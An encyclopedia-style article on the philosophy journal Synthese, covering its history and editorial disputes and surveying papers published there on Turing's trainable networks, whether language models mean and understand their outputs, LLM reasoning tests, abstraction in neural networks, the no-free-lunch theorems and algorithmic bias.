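# Synthese and its work on AI cognition and risk

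## The journal and how artificial intelligence entered it

Synthese is a peer-reviewed philosophy journal that publishes work on epistemology (the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief), logic, and the philosophy of science. It began in the Netherlands in December 1936, and Springer now publishes it. In recent years philosophers have used it to debate whether language models mean what they write, what a trained network can justify, and whether AI systems with the wrong goals could threaten humanity.

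*Synthese* is Dutch for "synthesis". The founding editors believed that the sciences, despite their specialisation, had an inner coherence, and they wanted the journal to make it explicit. The University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of Synthese* lists early Dutch-language articles on a supposed crisis of the principle of causality, on a new economics, on vitalism and mechanism, and on Hindu philosophy compared with that of Plato, Aristotle and Kant. Publication stopped from 1940 to April 1946, according to the catalogue of HKSYU Library in Hong Kong. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician known for work on the logic of knowledge and belief, was editor-in-chief from 1965 to 2002.

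The present editors-in-chief, as the Springer page of Synthese lists them, are Otávio Bueno, Wiebe van der Hoek and Kristie Miller. They divide the journal's interests into four areas:

- epistemology, methodology and philosophy of science;
- the foundations of logic and mathematics;
- formal methods in philosophy, including methods that connect it to other fields;
- ethics, and the history and sociology of logic, mathematics and science, where these contribute to the other areas.

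Artificial intelligence is not on the list, so a paper about it has to qualify as something else, such as epistemology or formal work. The condition on ethics probably explains much of why AI papers in Synthese lean towards knowledge, meaning and rational choice, and contain little about regulation.

The journal's impact factor, the average number of citations in a year to papers from the previous two years, was 1.3 for 2023. A comparison by the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science lists 1.3 for Synthese and 2.3 for itself in 2024. Synthese also reports 1.8 million downloads in 2024 and a median of six days from submission to first decision. Six days is too short for outside referees to report, so the median must mostly reflect the editors' own screening.

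### How a topical collection works

Much of the journal's recent AI work appears in topical collections, which are sets of papers on one theme that guest editors gather and the journal reviews. Some guest editors still use the older name, "special issue".

Prospective guest editors submit a proposal form to the editors-in-chief, according to Synthese's *Topical Collection Submission Information*. Under rules that the journal adopted after a dispute in 2011, at least three editors-in-chief had to agree that a proposal fitted the journal's scope. (A reader copied those rules into a comment on *Latest developments on the Synthese affair* (2013), on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts.) The guest editors then issue a call for papers, find outside reviewers and recommend which papers to accept, and the editors-in-chief make the final decision. Under the same rules, an accepted paper typically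 had at least two reviewers in its favour. In *CfP "Agency and Free Will in an Indeterministic World"*, Meincke (2025) told prospective contributors to a collection on free will that accepted papers are published one at a time, displayed together on the journal's website and reviewed in the same way as any other submission.

Guest editors therefore choose the theme and do most of the editorial work on each paper, while the editors-in-chief are responsible for the result. This arrangement has publicly failed twice.

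In January 2011 the journal printed "Evolution and Its Rivals", a special issue about intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Glenn Branch and James Fetzer were the guest editors. The papers had been online since 2009, and one of them, by Barbara Forrest, sharply criticised the work of Francis Beckwith. According to a letter from Branch and Fetzer in Evolving Thoughts' *Did Synthese bow to Intelligent Design pressure?* (2011), friends of Beckwith complained to the editors-in-chief, and two of the three asked Forrest to revise the published paper or have a disclaimer added. The third later assured the guest editors that both ideas had been dropped. The printed issue still carried a disclaimer, signed by all three, regretting that some unnamed papers fell short of the usual standards of politeness. One of the three, John Symons, denied that they had "caved"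 to lobbying or to threats of lawsuits, in a comment reprinted in Leiter Reports' *Branch and Fetzer Reply to the EICs of Synthese* (2011). He wrote that intemperate language had been printed and that the editors-in-chief, rather than the guest editors, were responsible. That November the journal announced new procedures for special issues. M-Phi's *Editorial changes for Synthese* (2011) reported that Symons had stepped down and that Bueno and van der Hoek had joined.

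In 2016, critics condemned passages in a paper by Jean-Yves Beziau as sexist and homophobic. The paper had appeared in a Synthese special issue on logic and relativity theory. According to the editors-in-chief, whose statement is reproduced in Daily Nous' *Statement from Synthese Editors / Moratorium on Special Issues* (2016), the guest editor had accepted 19 of the 27 submitted papers and rejected 8. The editors-in-chief had inspected 18 of the accepted papers but never received Beziau's, which they attributed to human error. They left his paper in the scholarly record and suspended new special issues while they reviewed their policies, which they expected to take two to three months.

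### Turing's trainable networks

Synthese was publishing work on AI long before chatbots, including Copeland and Proudfoot's *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996). Connectionism is the attempt to produce intelligent behaviour by training networks of simple, neuron-like units, and today's language models descend from it. Copeland and Proudfoot argued that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who gave computation its standard definition, was probably the first person to consider building computing machines from such units, connected largely at random. Their evidence is "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London.

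Turing called these networks "unorganised machines". The simplest, the A-type, has a large number of units, each in state 0 or 1. Every unit takes its two inputs from units picked at random, and a central clock makes all the units update together. If unit *r* listens to units *i* and *j*, its state at moment *m* is

$$s_r(m) = 1 - s_i(m-1) \times s_j(m-1)$$

A unit is at 0 only if both its inputs were at 1 a moment earlier. Logicians call this operation NAND, for "not and". Circuits of NAND units can compute any function whose inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s.

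A teacher can adjust Turing's B-type machine, unlike his A-type, because every connection contains a small switch. Each switch has a pair of units that store its setting by feeding signals to each other. In one setting the switch inverts the signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In the other it sends 1 whatever arrives, which in effect disables the connection. Someone who sets the switches one by one can organise a random network for a particular job. Turing described this as "appropriate interference, mimicking education", and thought that the cortex of an infant was an unorganised machine of the same general kind.

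Turing claimed that a B-type with enough units could do any required job, and could even become a universal machine, one able to run any program. The report contains no proof. Copeland and Proudfoot noticed that the claim is false for B-types as Turing defined them, and invited readers to try building a circuit for exclusive "or" (one or the other, but not both). Exclusive "or" requires the output to fall from 1 to 0 when the second input turns on, and the units can't do this. A unit with inverting switches on both inputs computes NOT(NOT *x* AND NOT *y*), which is equivalent to "*x* or *y*". With one connection disabled, the unit copies its other input, and with both disabled, it stays at 0. In none of these cases can raising an input from 0 to 1 lower the output.

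Copeland and Proudfoot's repair was to put two switches in a row on each connection, since two inversions cancel out and let the signal through unchanged. Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* accepts the flaw but calls the repair redundant, because leaving some connections without a switch is enough. It also correctly disputes Copeland and Proudfoot's statement that a switch alternates between its two behaviours only if something keeps interfering with it. Some starting states make a switch alternate by itself, and Turing's report lists alternation as a separate condition. The mistake does not weaken the historical claim.

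Turing also described a P-type, a modified computing machine with no neuron-like units. It starts with an incomplete table of instructions, fills each gap it reaches at random, and marks the entry as tentative. A trainer can then send a "pleasure" signal, which makes all tentative entries permanent, or a "pain" signal, which erases them. Working on paper, Turing managed to train a P-type with an external memory into a universal machine, but he found the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way one teaches a child. The method also required considerable intelligence from the trainer.

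Copeland and Proudfoot acknowledged that Turing had no algorithm for training B-types and seems never to have considered weighted connections, whose strengths a training procedure can raise or lower a little at a time. They thought these small adjustments made later training methods work, whereas a B-type's switches could only be flipped. Turing also did not influence the people who developed those methods. His report was not published until 1968, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built on other researchers' work to invent an early trainable network called the perceptron in the late 1950s, seems not to have heard of it. The claim that Turing came first looks sound on a narrower point, the idea of training a random network to compute a chosen function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had described networks of two-state neurons in 1943, said very little about learning.

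### Language models and three recent calls

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with a very large number of weighted connections, often many billions. Developers train it on a huge body of text by having it predict the next word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece of text more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is not yet a good assistant, so developers usually train it further to follow instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the LLM so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This faintly resembles Turing's pleasure and pain signals. Because RLHF rewards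 the answers raters like, it can reward fluent answers that are false.

Synthese published a special issue on decision theory and AI before large language models (LLMs) became a subject throughout philosophy. Three calls for papers with deadlines in 2026 give a fair picture of what the journal's guest editors now want to know.

Stefan Buijsman and Giorgia Pozzi of TU Delft and Markus Pantsar of RWTH Aachen are the guest editors of "Epistemic Agency in the Age of AI", which has a deadline of 1 February 2026. Their call for papers, reposted by the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR), defines epistemic agency as the ability to form and revise beliefs, share information and knowledge, and be recognised by others as a knower. The editors write that opaque AI systems seem to supply justifications for beliefs and to help scientists, but may also reduce people's autonomy, blur who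 is responsible for a belief, and entrench categories in a way that shuts out other evidence. Their suggested topics include the justification of AI outputs, scientific understanding, and epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers.

"The Philosophy of Generative AI: Perspectives from East and West" has a broader scope. Farina (2026), in *Final Reminder, CFP*, lists Mirko Farina and Fenrong Liu as its editors and gives 1 June 2026 as the deadline. The full text, in ISPR's *Call* for that issue, groups its questions under five headings: logic, epistemology, psychology, neuroscience, and the philosophy of mind and cognition. Under logic, the editors ask how to evaluate generative AI's reasoning, how to handle its inconsistency, and how to combine it with symbolic reasoning, which works by explicit rules. Under epistemology, they ask whether it could produce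 an "illusion of understanding". Other questions concern using AI to model the brain and minds that extend into machines. The editors encourage work that brings Eastern and Western thought together, though they don't name a particular Eastern tradition in their questions. They welcome papers on ethics only if they are exceptional, which fits the journal's stated scope. The editors planned to publish the issue on 1 November 2026.

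"Artificial Joint Intentionality: Skilled Social Interactions in the Age of AI" is a *Synthese* topical collection about interactions between people and machines. The deadline was 31 July 2026, according to PhilEvents' *CFP*. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as thoughts and words are, and joint intentional activity is roughly what people do when they act together towards a shared end. The central notion is the affordance, an opportunity for action that an agent's surroundings offer. A social affordance is one that another agent offers, as an outstretched hand offers a handshake. Designers give LLMs and social robots conversational cues of this sort, and people already treat the systems as collaborators, friends and even therapists. The guest editors ask whether these systems really offer social affordances or have social skills, whether they are agents at all, and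 whether it matters if the human partner thinks of the system as a tool.

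## Whether language models mean and understand what they write

When a chatbot writes "Aristotle was a pupil of Plato", we can ask whether the sentence means anything, whether the system has any thoughts about Aristotle, and whether it understands what it wrote. These questions can have different answers. A photocopied letter means the same thing as the original, although the photocopier has no thoughts, and a person can think of a face without using words.

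A metasemantics is a theory of what gives something its meaning. A mental metasemantics explains how thoughts and perceptions come to be about things, and a linguistic metasemantics explains how words do. Neither is a theory of understanding, which many people think requires something more, such as consciousness.

### Landgrebe and Smith against Søgaard

The exchange in Synthese on these questions began before ChatGPT. In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, which the journal printed in March 2021, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that neural networks cannot capture the meaning of language. Their main example was the Transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs.

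A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer then replaces every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors in the surrounding text:

$$x_i' = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector for token *j*. The weight $a_{ij}$ depends on how well tokens *i* and *j* match, which the network measures by multiplying two other transformed copies of their vectors. Training adjusts the transformations, so a pronoun's vector can come to include a large share of the noun it stands for. Engineers call this mechanism attention.

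Landgrebe and Smith defined meaning as the relevance to action and thought that people attribute to what they sense. They argued that people can attribute meaning because they are born with a good deal of knowledge about the world. Infants, for example, can track solid objects before they learn grammar. A network has only correlations between inputs and outputs. Landgrebe and Smith pointed out that in January 2019 Google Translate had turned the German surname Mehl into "flour". They also thought that networks could not work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", or in the same sentence with "quick" instead of "slow", because that takes knowledge of predators and prey. They proposed combining networks with formal logic and with hand-built classifications of the kinds of things that exist.

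These examples are now badly out of date. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use a very similar sentence, "The student chose the class because it was easy", to explain what attention lets a model infer. But Landgrebe and Smith also argued that correlations among signs never amount to meaning, and better translation does not refute that argument.

Anders Søgaard replied in Synthese in 2022. He began by correcting their claim that a Transformer compresses each sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and loses the relations between its words. A Transformer keeps a vector for every token, and engineers designed it to model those relations.

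Søgaard then distinguished inferential semantics from referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations among words and sentences, such as synonymy and what follows from what. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and the things they stand for. He thought that models plainly learn inferential semantics from text, so the serious dispute is about reference. Linking words to things is called grounding, and his argument that models can achieve it has two premises:

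1. The vector spaces of language models have nearly the same shape across languages, and often nearly the same shape as spaces that represent brain activity, perception or physical layout.
2. A learning method can line up two spaces of nearly the same shape with few labelled examples, and often with none.

If both premises are true, a method can match a model's words to things without anyone teaching it which word goes with which thing. Søgaard explains the first premise by saying that people use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they come across those things together.

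He illustrated the argument with a radio that contains a language model and a one-pixel camera. The radio is tuned to a talk station, and what its camera sees is unrelated to what the speakers say, so it cannot learn "violet" by pairing the word with a colour. But it can learn that speakers use "violet" and "purple" in similar ways. Eventually its map of colour words has the same shape as its camera's map of colours, and it can match words to colours by laying one map over the other. This fails if the colour words are all equally far apart, because then nothing shows which word belongs to which colour.

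The thought experiment is a good answer to the claim that reference cannot be learned. It is much weaker evidence that a text-only model refers to anything, because such a model has no camera and someone else has to do the matching.

Søgaard also denied that understanding requires awareness. He cites experiments in which people recognised words faster after seeing a related word too briefly to notice it. This suggests that people process some meaning unconsciously, although the participants were awake and already knew the language.

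Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, answered that "inferential semantics" in a machine is only syntax. They argued that once someone writes a sentence down, only a trace of the writer's intentions survives in the arrangement of the symbols, and only a human reader can recover the meaning. They added that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically. The short reply relies on their book to support that large claim. The point about syntax is partly a dispute over labels, since both sides accept that models capture patterns such as synonymy. Their real disagreement is about whether words still have meaning when a machine with no intentions produces them.

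### Grindrod's argument from language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also published in Synthese, argues that they can. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To find out whether an LLM's text is meaningful, we should apply a metasemantic theory.
2. The text is language, so the theory should be a linguistic one.
3. Such a theory need not require the producer of a sentence to have an intention, or any other meaningful mental state, behind it.
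4. At least two credible linguistic theories count LLM outputs as meaningful.
5. So even if LLMs have no thoughts about the world, their outputs may well be meaningful.

The second step matters because Grindrod thinks LLMs fail the mental test. He discusses a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that an internal state is about something only if it is causally connected to that thing and the system has acquired, through evolution or learning, a function directed at the world. A frog's tongue is for catching flies, so a frog that strikes at a speck of dirt has made a mistake. Predicting the next token, by contrast, is a task about words, and Grindrod argues that a model could learn it just as well from an invented language whose words stood for nothing.

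Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested that RLHF can supply the missing function when raters reward true answers. Grindrod replies that it would be odd if such a marginal stage of training gave a model intentionality, since most of the model's ability comes from earlier training. This is the weakest part of his paper, because a stage of training can add little to performance and still change what a system's internal states are for. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", in which people conclude that because developers first trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Grindrod's conclusion about words does not depend on his reply about RLHF.

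For the third step, he relies on the difference between starting a convention and following one. Somebody may have had to intend a word to have a certain meaning before it could become part of the language, but it does not follow that every later speaker needs the same intention.

His first theory comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. For Evans, a name belongs to a naming practice, a public body of information associated with the person named. Some of the information associated with the name "Aristotle" may be false, but the practice is still about Aristotle because some of its members, whom Evans called producers, dealt with him directly and added what they learned. Everyone who uses the name today is a consumer, someone who picks up the information and uses the name to refer to Aristotle without having met him.

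Grindrod argues that an LLM is also a consumer. It has stored a lot of information associated with "Aristotle" and can use it flexibly to answer questions. Unlike a person, it is never a producer of any name. Evans thought that speakers must also intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this condition, so he applies a modified version of Evans's theory.

Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics explains meaning by function. On this view, people keep copying a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. They have copied "Aristotle" for more than two thousand years because it lets them share information about one particular man. A new use of the name belongs to this lineage if the word's function helps to explain why it was produced, whatever the speaker is thinking. If an ant happens to trace "Aristotle" in the sand, the tracing is outside the lineage because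 the match is a coincidence. An LLM, by contrast, writes the name because its training text records how people have used it.

Grindrod wants to exclude very simple programs that choose each word by looking only at the word before. He says an LLM's analysis, unlike a simple program's, is deep enough to capture why people use a word. One well-known result provides some evidence for this. In a space of word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Even so, the difference looks like one of degree. The simple program also writes "Aristotle" only because people found the name useful, and Grindrod doesn't say how much analysis is enough.

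According to both theories, an individual speaker depends on a language that already exists. Thoughts don't depend on an existing system in this way, so it may be easier to produce a meaningful sentence than to have a meaningful thought.

### Do words need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject Grindrod's third step in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions, and that LLMs cannot have those intentions.

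Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. They argue that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker must somehow pick out the conventions of one of them.

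The intentions they have in mind are undemanding. They can be implicit, which means that the speaker need not be able to put them into words. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that LLMs have even these, for several reasons:

- Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units of language.
- "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment.
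- A Transformer can process proteins or brain scans equally well, so it has no way of registering that its input is language.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer semantic externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people inherit a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as the person they got it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the apparent meaning of chatbot text "ersatz meaning", which arises because readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had produced it.

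The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. Attention then mixes in the surrounding words, so "bat" gets a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Grindrod makes this point with "bank", which older systems represented by one fixed vector. The difference also affects what the model writes next, so it looks like a candidate for an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) similarly argues that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning implicitly represented rules that causally affect behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Davies in their account of implicit belief.

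They could reply that a model may separate two uses of "bat" without representing animals. They imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the training text were also the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This suggests that the weights alone don't determine what the words refer to, as an externalist would expect. On Evans's or Millikan's theory, the two models' outputs would differ in meaning because their words had different histories.

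Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more convincing about sentences whose meaning depends on context. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", it is unclear who was wearing whose glasses, and if an LLM wrote this, there might be no answer. Grindrod admits that words such as "that" are a problem for his view, because the usual alternatives to intentions include pointing and tone of voice, which LLMs mostly lack. He seems right to suggest that intentions may be one route to meaning among others. When a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. It is easier to believe that their first premise is too strong.

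### The apocalypse test

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Synthese, April 2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne leave open whether LLMs understand anything and ask where their abilities come from. They argue that new scientific knowledge begins in conversation within small groups of experts and reaches print only later. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists chose to ignore it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because they recognised the style as cranky. An LLM has no access to the conversations in which physicists learn to make such judgements.

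Collins and Thorne conclude that LLMs often seem to get cleverer because people have written more down. Their main example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. Switching to B wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. It later got this version right, and Collins and Thorne presume that it had picked up online discussion of Fraser's example or that developers had corrected it by hand.

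Collins and Thorne therefore invented a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor might well prefer a goat to a car, and should then stay with the first choice, which hides a goat two times out of three. In late April 2025 they gave the problem to 20 LLMs, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All 20 recommended switching, and none considered that the goat might now be worth more. Collins and Thorne also collected replies from 14 people and excluded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat was the better prize.

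The contrast is striking, but the test was small, and the exclusions matter because one excluded reply was a bare "yes", the answer the models gave. Two of the ten people also wrongly put the odds at 50:50, so people did better on context but not on probability. Another result fits the theory badly. Collins had earlier tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, though presumably nobody had published that version either. Collins and Thorne say that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle".

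They expected LLMs to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of publication, once people had discussed it. But anyone who thinks LLMs are getting better at reasoning would also expect them to solve it, so only tests on unpublished variants can distinguish the two explanations.

Collins and Thorne also describe the opposite problem, "overshadowing", in which people have written so much about a standard puzzle that a model gives the usual answer even when the question has changed. The blogger Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about a dead cat shut in a box with a nuclear isotope. It put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Collins and Thorne accept that overshadowing could explain the apocalypse answers too. In that case, the models failed because the problem was too familiar, and the test provides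 little evidence of how they handle new ones.

They conclude that the intelligence is in the humans. They accept that better design and training can improve LLMs, but write that LLMs fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the written record does not cover.

Millière and Buckner report wider evidence that an LLM's success can be fragile, since superficial changes to a task's phrasing or structure can make performance collapse. They add that a failure does not always show a missing ability, because something unrelated can interfere. Fragile answers are therefore consistent with Collins and Thorne's explanation but do not establish it.

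A result from October 2026 is a serious problem for the claim that LLMs fail on new questions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses in computer science. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers cannot be done in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network cannot be done in substantially fewer than *n*³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The model could not have copied this answer from existing writing, where the standard assumption was that no such method existed.

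Collins and Thorne do allow for machine discoveries in what they call "hypernormal" science, where experts agree so completely on the rules that research consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematical proof may qualify. But if a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine makes a discovery in it, no discovery could count against their view. The proof also built on human work. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which appeared the same month, cites papers on matrix multiplication from 1981 and 1982. Human mathematicians rely on old papers too, so this hardly shows that all the intelligence came from humans. The proof does not show whether a model could tell, as Collins's physicists could, that a competently written paper is not worth pursuing.

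## What machines can learn from data, and what people can learn from machines

Collins's physicists learned their general sense of what good work looks like from many particular conversations. Machine learning also has to get from particular cases to something general. Long before computers, philosophers argued about how a mind that meets only particular things can form general ideas, and what justifies it in expecting new cases to be like old ones.

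### Abstraction without magic

Empiricists hold that our ideas come from experience, but we experience only particular triangles, with specific sizes and angles. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this idea. He and David Hume thought that people reason with one particular triangle and ignore whatever is peculiar to it. Neither philosopher explained how people know what to ignore, or how they choose examples varied enough to stand for the whole class, a choice Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

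Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, proposed a mechanism to replace the "magic" of the title, drawn from deep convolutional neural networks, then the leading image-recognition systems. These networks must recognise a cat from different angles, even though a cat seen from the front looks more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Engineers call size, position and angle "nuisance variables" because they change the image without changing what it depicts.

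A convolutional network removes this variation a little at a time. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results, so the total is high where the image contains the feature the filter picks out. The network sets low totals to zero. Then, in a step called pooling, it divides the totals into patches and keeps only the highest in each.

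Take a row of five pixels in which 0 is dark and 1 is light, and a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The filter picks out edges where dark turns to light:

| Pixels | After the filter | After pooling in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |

The edge in the second row is one pixel further right than in the first, but pooling has removed the difference. In the third row the edge has moved into the next patch, so the output changes. One round of filtering and pooling therefore tolerates only small shifts. A deep network repeats the two steps many times, building lines from edges and shapes from lines, and tolerates more variation at each stage. Training sets the filter weights, so nobody has to define a chair for the network.

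Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction", because the network abstracts by repeatedly transforming its representation of the image. One format is more abstract than another, for a given set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. On this reading, Locke's general triangle is a region in a space of possible representations where the network has learned to put all triangles, rather than a picture with inconsistent angles.

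Buckner thinks a network can also solve Hume's problem, by running the transformations backwards to produce examples. By 2015 engineers had a network that could generate pictures of new chairs from various angles. But pooling discards information, so the output "1 0" doesn't show which of the first two rows produced it. Buckner cites evidence that the deeper layers of a network still contain much information about position and pose, and acknowledges that engineers often fill the gaps with assumptions about likely images or with extra layers trained separately. If the ability to generate images comes mostly from separate training, recognising chairs and imagining them are less closely connected than Buckner suggests.

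The performance figures in the paper are now out of date. Networks found chairs in a standard set of photographs with 50–70% accuracy, and the networks inside AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, won 85% of their games against another strong program without searching ahead. The philosophical argument depends more on whether brains abstract in a similar way. Buckner concedes that neuroscientists have revised the account of the visual cortex that inspired these networks, and that a small amount of added noise, which people hardly notice, can make a network confidently misclassify an image. Buckner answers that networks and brains share only a generic mechanism, which alternates between detecting features and tolerating variation. That is plausible, but it is better evidence that an ordinary mechanism can produce abstraction than that human abstraction works this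 way.

Buckner later extended the argument to other mental faculties in a 2024 book. New Books Network's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* places the book between the view that the mind starts as a blank slate and the view that it has innate faculties for particular subjects. Few empiricists now defend a truly blank slate, and a convolutional network isn't one either. Its designers have built in an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learning method to prefer some generalisations from its data over others. The assumption here is that the exact position of a feature rarely matters, so the network would do badly at a task in which a shift of one pixel changed the right answer.

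### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that a learning method cannot do without such assumptions, and that no assumption is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept the first conclusion but reject the second.

In a simple version, an algorithm has to sort cases into two classes after seeing some of them with their correct labels. If every possible labelling is equally likely to be the true one, then every algorithm *A* has the same expected error on the cases it has not seen:

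$$\mathbf{E}_{f \sim U}\,[L(A, f)] = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here *f* is the true labelling, *U* gives all labellings the same probability, and *L* is the share of unseen cases that the algorithm gets wrong.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use bowls of oatmeal as their example, and three bowls are enough to show why the theorem is true. Each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N). If the first two are tasty, two labellings fit the data, TTT and TTN. A learner who expects the third bowl to be like the first two is right in one labelling and wrong in the other, and so is a learner who expects it to be different. The same holds for any other results from the first two bowls, because each of the four possible pairs leaves one labelling in which the third bowl is tasty and one in which it isn't. Every rule for guessing from the first two bowls is therefore right about the third in exactly four of the eight labellings.

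Wolpert concluded that standard methods have no more formal justification than their opposites. Cross-validation, for instance, tests several learning algorithms on data held back from training and picks the best. According to Wolpert, it is no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to scientists. A scientist who chooses among a fixed set of favourite algorithms is in effect a learning algorithm too, so we have no reason, before looking at the world, to prefer one such scientist's hypothesis to another's.

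Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under it, a million tasty bowls give no evidence about the next one, so an assumption that sounds neutral amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Other critics had tried to show that the real world is more orderly than this, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics accepted a burden of proof that belonged to Wolpert. A weaker result holds without the assumption. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

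Their main point is that many standard methods need a model, which a person has to supply, as well as data. In empirical risk minimisation, the model is a set *F* of classifiers (rules for labelling cases), and the method picks whichever classifier made the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose *F* contains only "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty", perhaps because all the bowls come from one pot. After two tasty bowls, the method picks "every bowl is tasty". If either classifier in *F* is true, this choice is correct, and a method that picked the classifier with the most mistakes would be wrong.

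A more general guarantee applies to any finite *F*, provided that the *n* training examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same source:

$$\mathbf{E}[L(\hat f)] - L(f^*) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected error of the classifier that the method picks minus that of the best classifier in the model. With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the difference is at most about 6 percentage points. A million classifiers would raise this limit only to about 8 points. By the same mathematics, picking the classifier with the most mistakes leads to the worst one in the model, so the method is justified relative to a model while its opposite isn't.

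Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this moves the problem of induction without solving it. Someone still has to justify the model, usually by appeal to earlier experience, and that experience supports the model only given further assumptions. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, which is a local version of the uniformity of nature that Hume said nobody could prove. But the move is useful because a person can investigate whether these bowls came from one pot, whereas nobody knows how to investigate whether nature as a whole is uniform.

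The answer fits deep learning least well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the method is much harder to separate from the model in a deep network, and that researchers lacked a good explanation of why such networks generalise. Anyone who wants to justify relying on one therefore has to depend mostly on its test results.

### Proxies and social bias

In the Synthese paper *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson (2021) argued that all induction involves bias, because data alone never determine what to conclude. In this neutral sense, a robot that assumes light comes from above is biased, and this assumption helps it see. Social biases can arise in the same way.

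Johnson gives the example of a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. For each new person, it finds the five people closest in age whose ability is already known, and predicts the majority's ability. If the older people in its data were mostly bad with computers, it will classify a new older person as bad with them too, even though its code contains no rule about old people. The data may be skewed because someone collected or labelled them carelessly. They may also accurately record an unequal society, in which case better data collection will not help.

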